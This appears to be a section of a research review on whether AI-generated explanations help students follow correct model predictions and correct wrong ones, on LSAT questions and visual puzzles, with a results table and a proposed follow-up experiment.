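| Shown with the prediction | Accuracy | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions corrected |
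|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Model's explanations | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert explanations | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Model's probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Students who saw the model's explanations followed more of its right predictions and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to beat the model's own accuracy of 60%. They were also more accurate than each of the other groups, and the differences were statistically significant.

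The evidence on wrong predictions is less clear, because the paper gives the same test statistic for these corrections as for accuracy, which is probably a copying error. Its percentages imply that students corrected 38 of 80 wrong predictions with explanations and 22 of 80 without. By a rough calculation that treats every judgement as independent, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Even with explanations, the students failed to correct more than half of the wrong predictions.

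### Could the students check the explanations?

One possible reason for the benefit is that an LSAT question includes the argument it asks about. If an explanation misdescribes a premise, the student can check it against the text. Someone who reads a physics explanation without knowing the relevant law has nothing on the page to check it against. This fits Fok and Weld's view, as reported by Zhu and colleagues, that explanations rarely improve people's decisions because they don't help people verify the answer. It also fits the weaker results of Irons and colleagues, whose participants had an explanation instead of the article.

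Other results suggest that having the text available isn't enough. Students could have checked the expert explanations of the same LSAT questions in the same way, but their accuracy was 17 points lower with those than with the model's. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, people who saw Wikipedia passages with a wrong explanation did worse than those who saw the passages alone. Readers may not use a source in front of them if the explanation seems to settle the question.

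Cohen and colleagues also tested visual puzzles, in which people choose the panel that completes a grid of shapes. Everything needed to check an answer is visible in the puzzle. In a study of 100 students, accuracy was 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with different kinds of AI support. Adding a written explanation to the AI's prediction didn't significantly improve accuracy. Students who saw an explanation followed 84.2% of right predictions but corrected only 16.2% of wrong ones. That correction rate was the lowest of any group with AI support, although the differences between groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

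In a smaller study, 27 students saw a model's prediction and then a written explanation or a heatmap of the image areas that had influenced the model. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the prediction, then fell to 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence stayed about the same after the prediction but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a verbal explanation may be harder to check against a picture than against another text. But the explanations also differed in what they covered. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain the best choice. For the LSAT, they asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences about each of the four options, including how that option related to the question, and showed the output unedited.

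Comments on every option could help readers even if they never look back at the text. When the model has chosen the wrong option, its description of the right one may still be accurate enough for a student to recognize it as right. Unlike an ECQA-style refutation, such comments don't have to favour the chosen option. On the job question, the comments might be that applying often causes anxiety and that employment is what applicants hope to achieve, which the reader could then compare.

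The two tasks also used different models, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't isolate the cause of the difference. A follow-up could give all students the same LSAT questions and model predictions, with one group reading explanations of only the chosen option and the other reading explanations of all four. Half of each group would lose access to the text before reading the explanations. If explanations help because students can check them against the text, they should help much less without it.
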